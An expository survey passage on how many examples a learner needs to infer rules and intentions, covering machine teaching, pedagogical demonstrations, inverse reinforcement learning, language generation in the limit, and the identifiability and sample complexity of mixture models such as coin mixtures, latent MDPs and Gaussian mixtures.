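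TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c).

Suppose N messages are ranked by severity and staff forward every message at or above some threshold. A teacher needs two examples to show where the threshold is, the most severe message that staff don't forward and the least severe one that they do. A learner that chooses its own questions can ask about the middle message, discard half of the possible thresholds, and repeat. Random examples identify the threshold only once they include both of the messages the teacher would have chosen.

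| Who chooses the examples | Number in general | Number for N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2 | 2 |
| Learner, by asking | about log₂ N | 10 |
| Chance, for 95% confidence | about 3.7N | about 3,700 |

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) states that finding a threshold with error at most ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples, or on the order of log(1/ε) questions if the learner can ask them. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) notes that a teacher needs two examples, however small ε is.

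Goldman and Kearns observe that any series of questions and answers that identifies a rule is itself a teaching sequence, so a learner who asks questions can never identify a rule with fewer examples than the best teacher would use. For the eight rules in the previous section that count yes-or-no attributes, three chosen examples are enough (one for each attribute), while it takes eight random examples to reach a 95% chance of identifying the rule.

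Having a teacher choose the examples does not always help much. Suppose there are N messages, and the possible rules are "forward everything" and N rivals, each of which forwards all but one message, a different one for each rival. To teach "forward everything", the teacher has to show all N messages, because each rules out only one rival. If "forward everything" is removed from the class, the teacher can teach any remaining rule with a single example, the message that rule does not forward.

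In the inbox, the calm safety report and the parcel complaint together teach the safety rule, and the negative example is necessary. For more complicated rules, most of the examples may have to be negative. Goldman and Kearns consider rules that accept whatever falls inside a box in d dimensions. Two accepted points at opposite corners show that the box is at least that large, but it takes one rejected point just outside each of its 2d faces to show that it is no larger. A ten-dimensional box therefore needs two positive examples and twenty negative ones.

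### Teaching a goal by demonstration

In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) applied the idea to routes on a map. Their learner used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works out from people's actions how much they value different things. Here, it had to find the weights given to three features, such as types of terrain. It assumed that each demonstrated move was at least as good as the alternatives, and discarded every set of weights for which this was false. At each turn, the teaching algorithm added the demonstration that ruled out the most remaining sets of weights.

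The algorithm favoured starting points from which two routes were almost equally good. If a demonstrator takes a long detour when the short cut is only slightly worse, that choice shows roughly how large the penalty for crossing the terrain is. When the demonstrations instead followed the best route from random starting points, the learner needed 16 times as many demonstrations in two of the tasks and 8 times as many in the other two.

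People do not find such starting points easily. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people to teach one of the four tasks. The software drew the best route from any square that a person clicked, so the route could not be wrong. Only 5 of the 40 people without advice gave an optimal set of demonstrations. The other 40 received a hint to choose places where the alternatives were also good, and 17 of them gave an optimal set. In one task, the hint cut the average uncertainty about the weights from 0.54 to 0.30, but the best demonstration would have cut it to 0.0006.

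*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) identifies a flaw in this algorithm. If the demonstrator takes two equally good actions from the same place, the learner infers that their values are exactly equal. The weights that satisfy an exact equality have zero volume, so the algorithm measures no uncertainty and stops, even though those weights may represent very different goals. Brown and Niekum instead list the constraints that the demonstrator's full policy puts on the weights and look for the fewest demonstrations that impose them all. This is the set cover problem, which Goldman and Kearns had shown to be equivalent to finding the shortest teaching sequence. Finding the exact minimum can be intractable, but choosing demonstrations greedily comes within a logarithmic factor of it. In their example, a six-cell grid with white and grey cells, one optimal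 route leaves open the possibility that both colours have the same weight. Another optimal route, from the top right cell, is as informative as the entire policy.

Even without an algorithm, people behave differently when they know they are teaching. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, ran two experiments with 60 people each. In one, people moved to one of three goals on a grid, either just to reach it or to show a partner which goal it was. Those showing the goal took a path that distinguished it from the others on an average of 1.82 of 3 relevant trials, against 1.05 for those just doing the task. In the other experiment, people crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, each of which could be safe or penalised. Those showing a partner which colours were safe took detours over more of the safe colours, and went back over squares 1.38 times on average, against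 0.10 for those just doing the task. They earned as many points as the other group, and a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred the true rewards more accurately from their demonstrations.

A learner that knows someone is teaching it can also learn from what the teacher leaves out. In *Communication in Action* (2020), Ho, Cushman and colleagues compare this to hearing a friend say "I ate some of the pizza" and concluding that some is left. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018), Ho and colleagues showed 464 of the coloured-tile demonstrations to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgment were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been trying to teach, and 1.14 times as high when observers were told that the demonstrator was trying to teach them.

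### If the learner is wrong about being taught

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the risk with a robot that knows it may walk on pavement and wants to know whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is allowed, an ordinary walker uses grass or pavement equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Now the robot sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is an ordinary walker, then from even prior odds it puts the odds that grass is forbidden at 2 to 1. If it assumes the person is a teacher, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. It will be wrong if the person is really an ordinary walker who happened to choose the pavement although grass is allowed. The opposite mistake, reading a teacher as an ordinary walker, only leaves the robot less sure than it could be.

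Milli and Dragan prove that the same ordering holds whenever human and robot share a payoff U. Let H₀ be a human who just does the task and R₀ the robot's best response to H₀. Let H₁ be a human who teaches, and so does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and let R₁ be the best response to H₁. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, the second because H₁ improves on H₀ when the robot is R₀, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The worst of the four pairings is therefore R₁ with H₀, where the robot assumes the teacher is H₁ but the teacher is actually H₀.

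According to the theorem, R₁ should still do better than R₀ when people really are teaching. But when Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the coloured-tile demonstrations, R₁ did slightly worse even with people who had been asked to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only 70% of these people fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone doing the task. In a simulation of that mixture, R₁'s accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%. This drop was too small to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

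A designer can build software teachers and learners to suit each other, which avoids the mismatch. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) found that the best pairing was a demonstrator that aimed to teach and a learner that took this into account. But no pairing mastered all the goals with fewer than 100 demonstrations per goal.

### Valid examples without the rule

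A learner may not need to find the rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep Gold's game, with infinite languages, but ask the learner to produce a new string at each step instead of naming the language K. The learner *generates from K in the limit* if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to K and has not yet appeared among the examples. They prove that one algorithm achieves this for every countable list of languages, including those for which identification is impossible.

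For example, in their pair of languages, a learner that produces only even-length strings is right whether K is the even-length strings or all strings. Similarly, an assistant that forwards only safety reports does nothing wrong under the safety rule or the either-rule. This requires less than prediction does, because the learner picks its own cases and never has to decide about the parcel complaint.

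When the list of languages is finite, a fixed number of distinct examples is enough. Some groups of languages on the list have only finitely many strings in common. Once the learner has seen more distinct strings than any such group shares, the languages that still fit the examples must have infinitely many strings in common, all of which belong to K.

With an infinite list, the surviving languages may share nothing beyond the examples. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead keeps a language if that language contains all the examples and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also contains them. Each kept language therefore lies inside the one kept before it. At step n the algorithm outputs a new string from the last kept language among the first n on the list. Eventually the examples rule out every language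 before K on the list that doesn't contain K. From then on, K is kept and every later kept language lies inside it, so the output is valid, although the algorithm never identifies which kept language is K.

The chain can keep shrinking, so the algorithm may produce strings from an ever narrower part of K, like an assistant that correctly forwards complaints about batteries and nothing else. Requiring full coverage largely brings back the earlier obstacle. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for most lists of languages, no model in a large family can eventually produce only valid strings and still cover all of K.

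Partial coverage is possible. One measure lists the strings of K in a fixed order and takes the share of the first m that the learner ever produces, then finds the lower limit of that share as m grows. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that the original algorithm can score zero on this measure, while a later one always reaches one half. No method can guarantee more, because the adversary can show the first unused string on each turn. The same paper proves that validity can still force the learner to neglect parts of the language locally.

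Deadlines sharpen the conflict between breadth and avoiding errors. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) requires the learner to cover strings promptly, and proves strong impossibility results for learners that must eventually stop making errors. Breadth is possible again if the learner may make errors at a rate that falls to zero. For learners without deadlines, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs lists of languages for which a higher error rate does not increase the share covered, and leaves open whether it does for any other list.

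## If demonstrators have different intentions, how much must be seen of each?

In the office example, some staff follow the safety rule, others follow the anger rule, and nobody recorded who follows which. The assistant has to learn both the rules and the share of staff who follow each. If it sees too little of each person, it can't do this no matter how many people it observes.

### Why single observations are not enough

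A drawer of coins can stand in for the staff. Each coin has a *bias*, its probability of landing heads, which corresponds to an employee's probability of forwarding a calm safety report. If we repeatedly take out a coin at random, toss it once and put it back, we learn only the overall share of heads. A share of one half could come from fair coins, or from equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. The pooled inbox record had the same problem, because single observations reveal only the weighted average of the components, w₁μ₁ + … + wₘμₘ.

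Tossing each coin twice before putting it back tells us more than tossing it once. Fair coins give two heads a quarter of the time, while an equal mix of two-headed and two-tailed coins gives two heads half the time. Single tosses show only the average bias, pairs also show the average squared bias, and groups of n tosses show the average of every power of the bias up to the nth.

Pairs are still not enough for some drawers that hold only two kinds of coin.

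| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | half with bias 0.3, half with bias 0.7 | 20% with bias 0.1, 80% with bias 0.6 |
| Chance of heads on one toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of two heads in two tosses | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Chance of three heads in three tosses | 0.185 | 0.173 |

The chance of two heads is 0.29 for both drawer A (0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.7²) and drawer B (0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.6²). So even a million pairs would not distinguish the drawers, but groups of three can.

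### How large the groups must be

Vandermeulen and Scott prove that 2m − 1 observations per group are enough to identify any mixture of m components. They also prove that, for every m, groups of 2m − 2 are too small to identify some mixtures. Two components may therefore need three observations per group, and ten may need 19. Both results assume that the observations in a group are independent draws from the same component, which is false if an employee changes rules halfway through the log.

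The proof treats each component as a vector of probabilities. A coin with bias 0.3 becomes (0.3, 0.7), and a pair of tosses has the probabilities 0.09, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.49, which are all the products of two entries. This array is the vector's second *tensor power*. Groups of n observations correspond to the nth power. If two different mixtures gave the same distribution of groups, we would have

a₁p₁^(⊗n) + … + aₘpₘ^(⊗n) = b₁q₁^(⊗n) + … + bₘq_m^(⊗n).

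Cancelling any component that appears on both sides leaves at most 2m different vectors. None is a multiple of another, because each vector's entries add up to 1.

We pick one of these vectors, say p₁, and remove the others in turn. To remove q₁, we choose a vector z that is perpendicular to q₁ but not to p₁, and take the inner product of z with one factor of every term. The q₁ term becomes zero and the p₁ term does not. Each removal uses up one factor, and so one observation. With 2m − 1 observations we can remove all 2m − 1 other vectors, which leaves a₁ times a nonzero number equal to zero. So a₁ must be zero, which contradicts the assumption that p₁ was in the mixture. The tensor powers are therefore *linearly independent*, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero unless all the weights are zero.

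Coins show why one observation fewer may not be enough. In a group of 2m − 2 tosses, the number of heads has only 2m − 1 possible values. Each coin gives a vector of probabilities for these values, so any 2m different coins give 2m vectors in 2m − 1 dimensions, and some weighted sum of them is zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side and rescaling produces two mixtures of m coins each that give the same probabilities for groups of this size. Drawers A and B come from doing this with the biases 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. Vandermeulen and Scott point out that any two distinct distributions could replace heads and tails, so the failure is not limited to coins.

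### When fewer observations will do

The argument spends one observation on each rival vector, which is sometimes wasteful. If every k components are linearly independent, a single z can be perpendicular to k − 1 of them at once. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, show that the group size n then only needs to satisfy

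n ≥ (2m − 1)/(k − 1),

and that no smaller size works for every such mixture. (A rival mixture's components may be less varied than the true ones, so their proof needs a stronger tool, Kruskal's theorem on three-way arrays.) Any two different distributions are linearly independent, so k is at least 2, which gives the original 2m − 1. For ten components, the requirement falls from 19 observations to 7 if every four are independent, and to 3 if all ten are.

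This can't help with coins, because any three vectors with two entries are linearly dependent, but it can help with richer observations. Suppose the log shows what kind of message each employee handled as well as the response, and that all four inbox rules (safety, anger, either and both) are in use. The four rules are linearly dependent, because an equal mix of the first two gives the same observations as an equal mix of the other two, as in the pooled record. But any three are independent, so four random messages per employee are enough, rather than the seven required in the general theorem.

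Also ruling out rivals with more components than the true mixture requires 2m observations per group in general, or four if the components are linearly independent.

Pairs of demonstrations are enough when the components are *jointly irreducible*, which means that no weighted sum of them with a negative weight is a valid distribution. This holds if half the staff follow the safety rule and always forward calm safety reports, while the other half follow the anger rule and never forward them, because a negative weight would give a probability below 0 or above 1. But if everyone slips one time in ten, the probabilities of forwarding become 0.9 and 0.1, and pairs of calm safety reports would look the same if about 61% of staff forwarded 82% of them and the rest forwarded none.

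*Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (Ritchie, Vandermeulen and Scott, 2020) gives a method whose estimates approach the true components as the number of groups grows, provided the mixture is identifiable. One application is detecting nuclear material, where two side-by-side detectors can catch a pair of particles from the same unknown source.

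### How little a small group tells

Groups of three distinguish drawers A and B in principle, but each group provides very little evidence. The chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 heads are 0.185, 0.315, 0.315 and 0.185 for drawer A, and 0.197, 0.279, 0.351 and 0.173 for drawer B. The total variation distance is 0.048 and the KL divergence is 0.0049 nats. By comparison, three tosses of a single coin with a bias of either 0.3 or 0.7 give about 1 nat, some 200 times as much.

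Larger groups are much more informative. The table applies the earlier error bound ½Bⁿ, where B is the Bhattacharyya coefficient between the two drawers and n is now the number of groups.

| Tosses per group | KL divergence per group (nats) | Groups sufficient for 5% error | Tosses in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | no number is enough | – |
| 3 | 0.005 | about 1,875 | about 5,600 |
| 5 | 0.035 | about 270 | about 1,350 |
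| 10 | 0.19 | about 50 | about 500 |

Going from three tosses to ten multiplies the evidence per group by almost 40 and cuts the total number of tosses needed by a factor of about 11. For the firm, ten messages from each of 50 employees would provide more evidence than three messages from each of 1,000. But it can't watch just one employee, because one person's log shows only one intention. The table also assumes that only these two drawers are possible. Estimating an unknown drawer takes more data, especially when its coins have similar biases.

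### When each demonstration is a run of actions

A recorded run is also a group of observations from one source, but its steps depend on one another. In a *Markov chain*, the next state depends only on the current one. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds actions that influence the next state. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) studies runs from K such processes when nobody knows which process produced each run.

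Their method takes two stretches from each run, far enough apart to be nearly independent. It estimates from each stretch where each action leads from each state, then multiplies the two estimates. Averaged over many runs, these products reveal the few directions in which the K processes can differ. The method compares runs only along those directions, which removes much of the noise, and clusters the runs that are close together.

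About K²S runs of length K^(3/2) × t_mix are enough to label every run correctly, ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the particular processes. S is the number of states, and t_mix, the *mixing time*, is roughly how long it takes for a process's state to stop depending on where it started. The required length doesn't grow with S because the right directions are found mostly by pooling all the runs. The ignored constants can be very large, though, when the processes are similar.

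Kausik and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 runs through an 8-by-8 grid with two versions. It labelled 96.6% of runs correctly on average, compared with 73.2% for the usual alternative, *expectation-maximisation* (EM), from random starting points. EM repeatedly guesses the labels from the current models, then refits the models to those guesses. The new method's clustering improved sharply once runs were 60 to 70 steps long, nearly three mixing times.

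The guarantee depends on the same action having different effects, as it did in the two grids. People with different intentions in the same environment don't meet this condition, because an action has the same effects whoever takes it. The Markov chain version can still separate them if each state of the chain is a state-action pair, since people who choose differently then produce different chains.

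### How length makes up for small differences

Mixtures of this kind can be far harder for a learner that has to act. In a *latent Markov decision process*, chance picks one of M decision processes at the start of each episode, and the learner acts in it without knowing which. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, prove that finding a policy within ε of the best can take on the order of

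(SA/M)^M / ε²

episodes, where A is the number of actions. With 100 combinations of state and action, (SA/M)^M is 2,500 for two processes and 3.2 million for five. The worst case works like a combination lock. One sequence of M actions earns a reward in one of the processes, and every wrong sequence earns nothing and gives no hint. This is a difficulty of exploration, so a demonstrator who knew the combination could remove it.

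The difficulty also disappears if the learner finds out after each episode which process it was in. Kwon and colleagues show that a polynomial number of episodes is then enough, however similar the processes are. An office could do this by asking staff afterwards which rule they had followed. Without these labels, they obtain a similar guarantee if the processes are well separated, the episodes are long enough and the learner starts from a roughly correct model. In their simulations with seven processes, a learner that inferred the labels did as well as one that received them when it started from a good model. When it started from a poor model, it settled on a worse policy.

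Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, work out how long the episodes must be. They assume that any two of the L processes differ, for every state and action, by a total variation distance of at least δ in where that action leads. Up to a constant factor, learning from a polynomial number of episodes requires a length of at least

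H ≈ log(L/ε) / δ².

Their algorithm succeeds at a length only slightly greater, with the number of states and 1/δ also inside the logarithm.

A long episode helps because small differences accumulate over its steps. Each step multiplies the Bhattacharyya coefficient between two processes by at most about e^(−δ²/2). After h states, the most probable process is therefore the wrong one with probability at most

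L × e^(−δ²(h−1)/2).

With four processes and δ = 0.2, this falls to 1% after 301 states. Eight processes would need only 35 more, because the required length grows with the logarithm of the number of processes. Once an episode is long enough for the learner to infer its label, the task is nearly as easy as when someone provides the labels afterwards.

Shorter episodes bring back the problem of drawers A and B. Chen and colleagues construct two mixtures that share no components, and whose components all differ from one another by at least δ. Yet groups of H observations from one mixture have almost the same distribution as groups from the other.

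Requiring a difference at every step is a strong requirement, since the safety rule and the anger rule agree on 98% of messages. Chen and colleagues also cover processes that differ only occasionally, as long as the evidence over a whole run grows fast enough. The inbox rules differ in this way, and the earlier bound of 287 random messages applies if the assistant knows that an employee follows one of these two rules.

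### Sorting demonstrations by intention

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that every demonstration serves the same goal. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) combines it with expectation-maximisation to handle several goals. The algorithm starts with random goals. It calculates how probable each demonstration would be under each goal, divides the demonstration among the goals in proportion to those probabilities, re-estimates each goal from its share of the demonstrations, and repeats these steps.

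The clustering algorithm was tested on a small grid with puddles, using five runs by a demonstrator who avoided puddles and seven by one who ignored them. It was set to look for five intentions and found the two real ones and three copies. One run by the second demonstrator could have come from either intention, so clustering can't determine which one produced it. After the first round, the algorithm gave that run a 0.3 probability of belonging to the demonstrator who avoided puddles.

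In another test, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, one of which avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road. The algorithm clustered these recordings and then had to imitate a new run in that style. It earned more reward than a learner that used only the new run, and more than a learner that treated all the recordings as the work of one driver. (Each cluster provides a goal that explains its runs, though other goals might explain them equally well.)

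EM can get stuck on a poor set of clusters that no small change improves. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, therefore give it a better start by grouping runs with similar features, such as the kinds of terrain they cross. Their theory assumes that most of the runs each intention can produce are typical of it. These typical runs must lie close together in feature space and be separated by a clear margin from runs the intention would not produce. The remaining runs may overlap with other clusters, but only to a limited extent.

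Under these conditions, Snoswell and colleagues prove that the starting point is near-optimal, meaning only that another round of EM would barely change the clusters. The error shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, towards a floor of twice the share of runs that the initial grouping may misplace. However, another round of EM might also barely change a wrong answer, and the theorem assumes that the initial grouping is mostly right. Their experiments provide stronger support, because this start helped EM avoid poor solutions even in some cases that did not meet the assumptions. The team also used it to find distinct driving styles in GPS records from taxis in Porto.

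### When the actions themselves are hidden

Differences in demonstrators' intentions can also help a learner. Online videos show what happened but usually not which buttons someone pressed. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a television that keeps changing channel. The video doesn't reveal whether someone is using a remote control or the set is faulty.

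Here the learner knows who was watching, and the hidden components are the actions. For viewer e in situation o,

p(next | o, e) = Σₐ p(next | o, a) × πₑ(a | o),

where πₑ(a | o) is the viewer's probability of choosing action a. One viewer is not enough. If two outcomes are equally common, there may be two actions that each guarantee a different outcome, or two that each favour one outcome by three to one. If the viewer chooses both actions equally often, the video looks the same in either case.

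Several viewers can settle the question if they choose differently and affect the television only through their actions. Schur proves that enough variety in their choices identifies the actions' effects and each viewer's habits, but not the actions' names, which a few labelled examples then supply. Among the explanations that fit, the method picks the one in which the actions' effects are least spread out.

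The viewers must differ greatly. With only two actions, Schur's condition means that in every situation one viewer always takes the first action and another always takes the second. Suppose instead that both viewers take each action some of the time, and the channel changes 20% of the time for one viewer and 60% for the other. The method would estimate that one action changes the channel 20% of the time and the other 60%, even if the true figures were 10% and 90%. More footage of the same two viewers would not correct the error.

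## How different must the intentions be for a feasible amount of data?

Enough observations from each demonstrator can make a mixture identifiable, but the learner may still need billions of demonstrators when the intentions are similar.

Suppose people guide a robot arm past a laptop, and the robot records only the closest distance on each pass. Some people aim to stay 24 cm away and others 26 cm, but their distances vary because nobody's hand is perfectly steady. The usual model of such variation is a *Gaussian*, or bell curve, which has a mean (here, the distance people aim for) and a variance. The square root of the variance is the *standard deviation*, and about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. If nobody notes who belongs to which group, the recorded distances follow a *Gaussian mixture*. With two groups, it has five unknowns: two means, two variances and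 the first group's share.

The learner can get more from a distance than from a forward-or-leave response, because it can raise the distance to any power. The average of the rth power is the rth *moment*. Learning about the rth power of a coin's bias took r tosses of the same coin, but single distances give every moment. Moitra and Valiant (2010), in *Settling the Polynomial Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians*, credit Teicher with proving in 1961 that different Gaussian mixtures always have different distributions. One record per person is therefore enough, in principle, to tell such mixtures apart.

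### Two groups

In 1894, Karl Pearson used moments to explain the forehead measurements of a population of crabs as a mixture of two species. He had five unknowns, so he used five moments. Two valid mixtures matched all five, and he chose the one whose sixth moment was closer to the data.

Hardt and Price (2014), in *Tight Bounds for Learning a Mixture of Two Gaussians*, build their lower bound from a pair of this kind. Below is their pair, expressed as distances from the laptop with an overall standard deviation of 4 cm.

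| | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 50% of people, mean 24.0 cm, standard deviation 3.81 cm | 30% of people, mean 23.8 cm, standard deviation 3.76 cm |
| Second group | 50% of people, mean 26.0 cm, standard deviation 3.94 cm | 70% of people, mean 25.5 cm, standard deviation 3.99 cm |

The first five moments are the same under A and B. The sixth moments, measured around the common average of 25 cm, are about 61,156 and 61,164, a difference of 8. But the sixth power of a single deviation typically differs from its average by about 400,000, so even a learner that knows the truth is either A or B needs roughly 2 billion distances to choose correctly 95% of the time.

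If two mixtures with overall standard deviation σ first differ at the rth moment, and by a fixed amount, the spread of the rth powers grows like σ^r, and the number of records needed grows like its square, σ^(2r). Hardt and Price prove that no method can improve on this rate, because adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to two distributions that share their first r − 1 moments reduces the squared Hellinger distance between them to order 1/σ^(2r). For A and B, r is 6, so the number of records needed grows like σ^12. Hardt and Price also give an algorithm that needs no more than this, up to a constant factor, provided neither group's share is close to zero.

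| Task | Records needed if σ = 4 cm | Records needed if σ = 8 cm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a single group aims for 24 or 26 cm | 44 | 174 | 4 times |
| Decide between mixtures A and B | about 2 billion | about 9 trillion | 4,096 times |

The learner has two known candidates in both rows. The first task is easier because its candidates already differ in their average.

Learning only the overall distribution of distances takes much less data than estimating the groups' means. Hardt and Price cite earlier results showing that about 1/ε² records, ignoring logarithms, bring the total variation error down to ε, however large σ is. Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the data by four. Estimating the means to within εσ can take on the order of 1/ε^12 records, so halving that error multiplies the data by 4,096.

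The twelfth power applies when the groups overlap heavily. If their means are at least a fixed fraction of σ apart, 1/ε² records are enough, which is what the learner would need even with every record labelled. For separations in between, telling the groups apart takes on the order of (σ²/D)⁶ records, where D is the larger of the squared difference between the means and the difference between the variances. Recording more measurements on each pass multiplies the general bound by only a logarithmic factor.

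### Many groups

A mixture of k groups has 3k − 1 unknowns, and Hardt and Price show that two clearly different mixtures can agree on the first 3k − 2 moments. Recovering the groups can therefore take on the order of σ^(6k−2) records. For three groups, doubling σ multiplies that number by 65,536.

The number of groups can be a problem even if σ stays fixed. Suppose there are eleven groups, with the aims of adjacent groups one standard deviation apart. Their shares follow a bell curve, with 40% of people in the middle group, 24% in each group beside it, 5% in each of the next, and so on down to about one in a million at the ends. Their pooled distances look almost exactly like those of a single group with a standard deviation 1.41 times as large, and choosing between the two explanations takes about 2 billion records. With about 45 groups half a standard deviation apart and the same overall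 spread, it takes about 10^35 records.

Moitra and Valiant use this imitation to prove that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of groups. They add the same extra groups to both mixtures so that no share is negligible. With m groups, the densities of the two mixtures differ by a total of at most e^(−m/30), for large m. For any fixed number of groups, though, they give an algorithm that needs an amount of data polynomial in the number of measurements and in 1/ε.

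Keeping the groups far enough apart prevents this kind of imitation. In *On Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians*, Regev and Vijayaraghavan (2017) consider k groups of equal size, with d measurements per record and *spherical* noise, meaning noise that is equally large in every direction. Separation is the smallest distance between two groups' means, measured in standard deviations. They prove that a separation of order √log k is enough to recover the means from a number of records polynomial in k, d and 1/ε. At separations of smaller order, the number of records needed can exceed every fixed power of k.

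The logarithm arises because any of the wrong groups could fit a record better than the right one. If the learner knows the means, a given wrong group does so with probability at most ½e^(−Δ²/8), where Δ is the separation in standard deviations. By the union bound, the labelling error for k groups is then below 5% if Δ is at least √(8 ln(10k)), which is 6.1 for ten groups and 8.6 for a thousand. The same logarithm appeared when a learner had to choose among many known rules, but here the learner must also find the means.

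### Most mixtures have a near twin

Regev and Vijayaraghavan's lower bound uses a packing argument, so it doesn't depend on finding one unlucky pair. For example, suppose there are 40 possible aims and 20 equally large groups, each with a different aim. There are about 138 billion ways to choose the 20 aims. If we divide the range of each mixture's first three moments into 1,000 intervals per moment, we get a billion boxes. At most a billion mixtures can be alone in a box, so more than 99% share one with another mixture that has nearly the same three moments.

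Two mixtures that match in only three moments can be told apart with relatively little data, but the argument becomes stronger as k grows. A space with on the order of log k dimensions has room for many more than k well-separated aims. The number of mixtures grows exponentially with k, while the number of moments up to any fixed order grows only as a power of log k. Most mixtures therefore nearly match some other mixture in many moments, and the Gaussian noise obscures the differences in the rest. Most mixtures are still hard to learn when the aims are drawn at random from a ball.

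The problem can be easier in much higher dimensions. Regev and Vijayaraghavan describe methods for learning most mixtures without any minimum separation when the number of dimensions grows as a power of k, because the means then tend to point in independent directions. These methods fail if the means lie in a low-dimensional subspace, as they would if people differed only in how far they stayed from the laptop.

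*A Fourier Approach to Mixture Learning* (Qiao, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2022) shows that less separation is enough in low dimensions. The threshold is near d/√log k when the number of dimensions, d, is well below log k. On a line, k groups can therefore be much less than one standard deviation apart, and a polynomial number of records is still enough. This is because an aim on a line has only two nearest neighbours, whereas in log k dimensions it can have very many at about the same distance. The theorem requires every group's share to be of order 1/k, which excludes the bell-shaped shares in the example of eleven groups.

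Their method measures how strongly the record varies at different frequencies. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 weakens the signal at frequency ξ by a factor of e^(−ξ²/2), so measuring it takes about e^(ξ²) times as many records, which is about 8,000 times as many at frequency 3 and 4 × 10^15 times as many at frequency 6. Closer groups produce finer patterns, which appear only at higher frequencies. Qiao and colleagues lower the frequencies they need by giving more weight to records near the point where they are looking for a group.

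A modest number of records is enough once the separation is of order √log k. Kwon and Caramanis (2020) prove in *The EM Algorithm gives Sample-Optimality for Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* that, ignoring constants and logarithms, about kd/ε² records are enough for k groups, d measurements per record and an error ε of up to 1/k. With ten groups, three measurements and an error of a tenth of a standard deviation, kd/ε² is 3,000.

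### How the assumptions change the cost

The amount of data needed depends on more than the smallest gap between groups. In *Pair Correlation Factor and the Sample Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures*, Aryan (2025) multiplies the distances from one group's mean to all the others, so the product is small when several means are close together. For one-dimensional groups of equal size and known, equal variance, the number of records needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε² divided by the square of the smallest such product.

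Suppose the smallest gap between means is ε and the learner must find each mean to within a hundredth of that gap. If the close means come in isolated pairs, the data needed grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving the gap multiplies it by 16. If three means are in a row, each ε from the next, the data needed grows like 1/ε⁶, and halving the gap multiplies it by 64. Both factors are far below 4,096 because the learner knows the variances and shares, which leaves the groups fewer ways to compensate for one another. The constant in Aryan's bound still grows at least exponentially with the number of groups.

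Coins have a similar difficulty without any Gaussian noise. Consider again drawer A, which holds coins with biases 0.3 and 0.7 in equal numbers. A method that dates back to Prony in 1795 finds the biases as the roots of a polynomial, x² − ax + b. The moments M₁, M₂ and M₃ of the biases must satisfy

M₂ = aM₁ − b and M₃ = aM₂ − bM₁.

For drawer A, the moments are 0.5, 0.29 and 0.185. Solving the equations gives a = 1 and b = 0.21, with roots 0.3 and 0.7. If sampling error changes the third moment from 0.185 to 0.173, the solution becomes a = 0.7 and b = 0.06, with roots 0.1 and 0.6, which are the biases in drawer B. The solution is so sensitive because finding a involves dividing by M₂ − M₁², the variance of the biases, which is only 0.04 here and would be even smaller if the coins were more similar.

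*The Sparse Hausdorff Moment Problem* (Gordon, Mazaheri et al., 2020) analyses this method for k kinds of coin whose biases are at least ζ apart. With 2k tosses per coin, the number of coins the method needs grows like (1/ζ)^O(k) divided by the square of the rarest kind's share. The number of coins must still grow exponentially with k if the number of tosses per coin is any fixed multiple of k, but the problem becomes easy at around k² log k tosses per coin. Biases also lie between 0 and 1, so k of them cannot all be more than 1/(k − 1) apart. Adding kinds of coin therefore eventually forces their biases closer together, whereas groups with different distances can spread out.

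Sometimes the learner doesn't need to separate nearly identical groups. *Efficient Algorithms for Sparse Moment Problems without Separation* (Fan and Li, 2023) measures error by how much of the estimated mixture's weight must move, and how far, to match the true mixture. By this measure, treating two coins with biases 0.50 and 0.51 as one adds little error. The method requires no minimum separation between groups, but the number of samples grows like (k/ε)^O(k) for k groups and error ε.

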